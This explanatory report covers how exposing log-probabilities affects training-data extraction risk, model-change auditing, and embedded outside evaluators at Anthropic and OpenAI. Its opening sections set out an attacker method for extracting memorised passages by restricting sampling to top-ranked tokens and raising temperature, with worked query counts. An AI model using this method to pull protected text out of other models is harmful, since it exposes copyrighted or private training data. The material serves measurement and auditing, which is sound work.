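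One direct measure of the risk is the number of queries an attacker would need. A model is (l, b)-inextractable if getting it to produce any protected passage of l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ queries on average, which is 1,024 queries when b = 10.

The calculation is for a worst-case attacker who already knows the passage, supplies the text that comes before it and controls how the API picks tokens. If the correct next token is the fourth most likely, the attacker can limit the choice to the top four and raise the temperature until all four are almost equally likely. The correct token then has a nearly 1/4 chance of being picked. No setting can give it a better chance, because the three tokens ranked above it are always at least as likely. In general, a token of rank r has a chance of at most 1/r.

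If a passage has four tokens that rank first, second, first and fourth, the attacker's chance of getting all of them is at most 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4, or 1/8. At 1/8, the attacker would need eight queries on average, so b is 3.

The estimate also depends on how many log-probabilities the API returns. For a token outside the displayed list, Liu and colleagues replace 1/r with the probability the model gives that token. If the API in the example showed only the top two tokens and the last token had a probability of 1%, the chance would fall to 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/100, or 1/200. The passage would then take 200 queries, and b would be about 7.6.

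In tests of open-weight models on text from BookSum, a collection built from books, an attacker with a budget of 2³² queries (about 4.3 billion) could extract 20% of the passages from Llama-3.1-8B. The share fell to 0.4% for a version further trained to follow instructions and avoid reciting text, and to 0.03% when access to log-probabilities was also limited.

Part of that last reduction comes from the formula, which gives a lower risk whenever the API shows fewer tokens. Hiding log-probabilities makes the best settings harder to find, but an attacker who guessed those settings could still use them if the API allowed it. Liu and colleagues list Claude's API as returning no probabilities but letting customers control how it picks tokens, while GPT-5's API offered neither probabilities nor that control.

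Withholding log-probabilities also makes the risk harder for outsiders to measure. Anyone with a model's weights can find the rank of every token in a passage by running the model over it once. If an API returns the 20 most likely tokens at each step, an auditor can send the passage one token at a time and check whether each next token is on the list. If the API returns only text, the auditor has to sample many replies and may miss passages that a more persistent attacker would find.

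### Options between public access and withdrawal

The best argument for public log-probabilities is that outsiders can use them without the provider's permission. A university group can monitor hundreds of endpoints for the price of a textbook and publish the results. The argument is especially strong for companies that host open-weight models. These companies have little to hide, and they accounted for nearly all the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected.

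Providers of closed models can reply that they don't know what else outsiders could learn from log-probabilities. Researchers worked out how to recover an output layer, a number format and hidden prompts only after the interfaces that exposed them were in use. Withdrawing log-probabilities protects a provider from attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it does little to prevent copying from text, and much of the harm falls on auditors.

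Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places would be a reasonable compromise for detecting changes. It would hide a model's number format, and every change in the survey of 189 endpoints was at least 100 times larger than the rounding step. However, it might hide the effect of a single fine-tuning step, and it wouldn't make distillation much harder.

A provider could also delay releasing log-probabilities, for example by publishing them monthly for a fixed set of prompts. Auditors would still learn of changes, though late, and a few one-token responses would be almost useless for training a student model. However, a provider who knows the prompts can give consistent answers to those and change everything else. Chauvin and colleagues raise this possibility for their own method, and note that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than not disclosing its updates.

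Offering log-probabilities only on older models would let researchers keep developing their methods, with little risk to a company's newest work. But an auditor can't use log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 to check whether OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra last week.

Another option is to give approved researchers fuller access than the public gets. Its value depends on who approves them and what they can publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and brought outside evaluators into their offices.

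### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company can study what no public API shows. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. It cites the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which it says tests of a final version could not have caught.

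METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, already had some access of this kind. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally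 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it considers them justified.

The architecture category could cover many of the facts outsiders have inferred from log-probabilities, including a model's hidden width. An evaluator who found such a fact might not be allowed to publish it.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

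OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, which is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own arrangements:

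| Evaluator and company | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not stated | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say |
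| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models used only internally |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will give its complete findings, including any left out of the public version, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

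OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

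These descriptions don't establish whether the evaluators get token probabilities. Transluce doesn't include them in its list of what it can use, and they aren't in the list of shared resources that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI. Сизов doesn't mention them when discussing METR's work at Anthropic. Evaluators who can run a model with internal tools may well be able to get them. Goodfire, which will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models, may have the internal vectors from which a model computes its logits. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused, so the public might learn whether OpenAI refused a request for log-probabilities.

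Even evaluators with complete access can vouch only for the models they examined. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI could update a model the day after it ends. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators face the same problem when they assess a model once and assume that the API will keep serving it. An evaluator could record a model's log-probabilities for a few short prompts during the assessment and publish them with the report. Customers could then check whether they were still getting the tested model, but only if the API returned log-probabilities to them.
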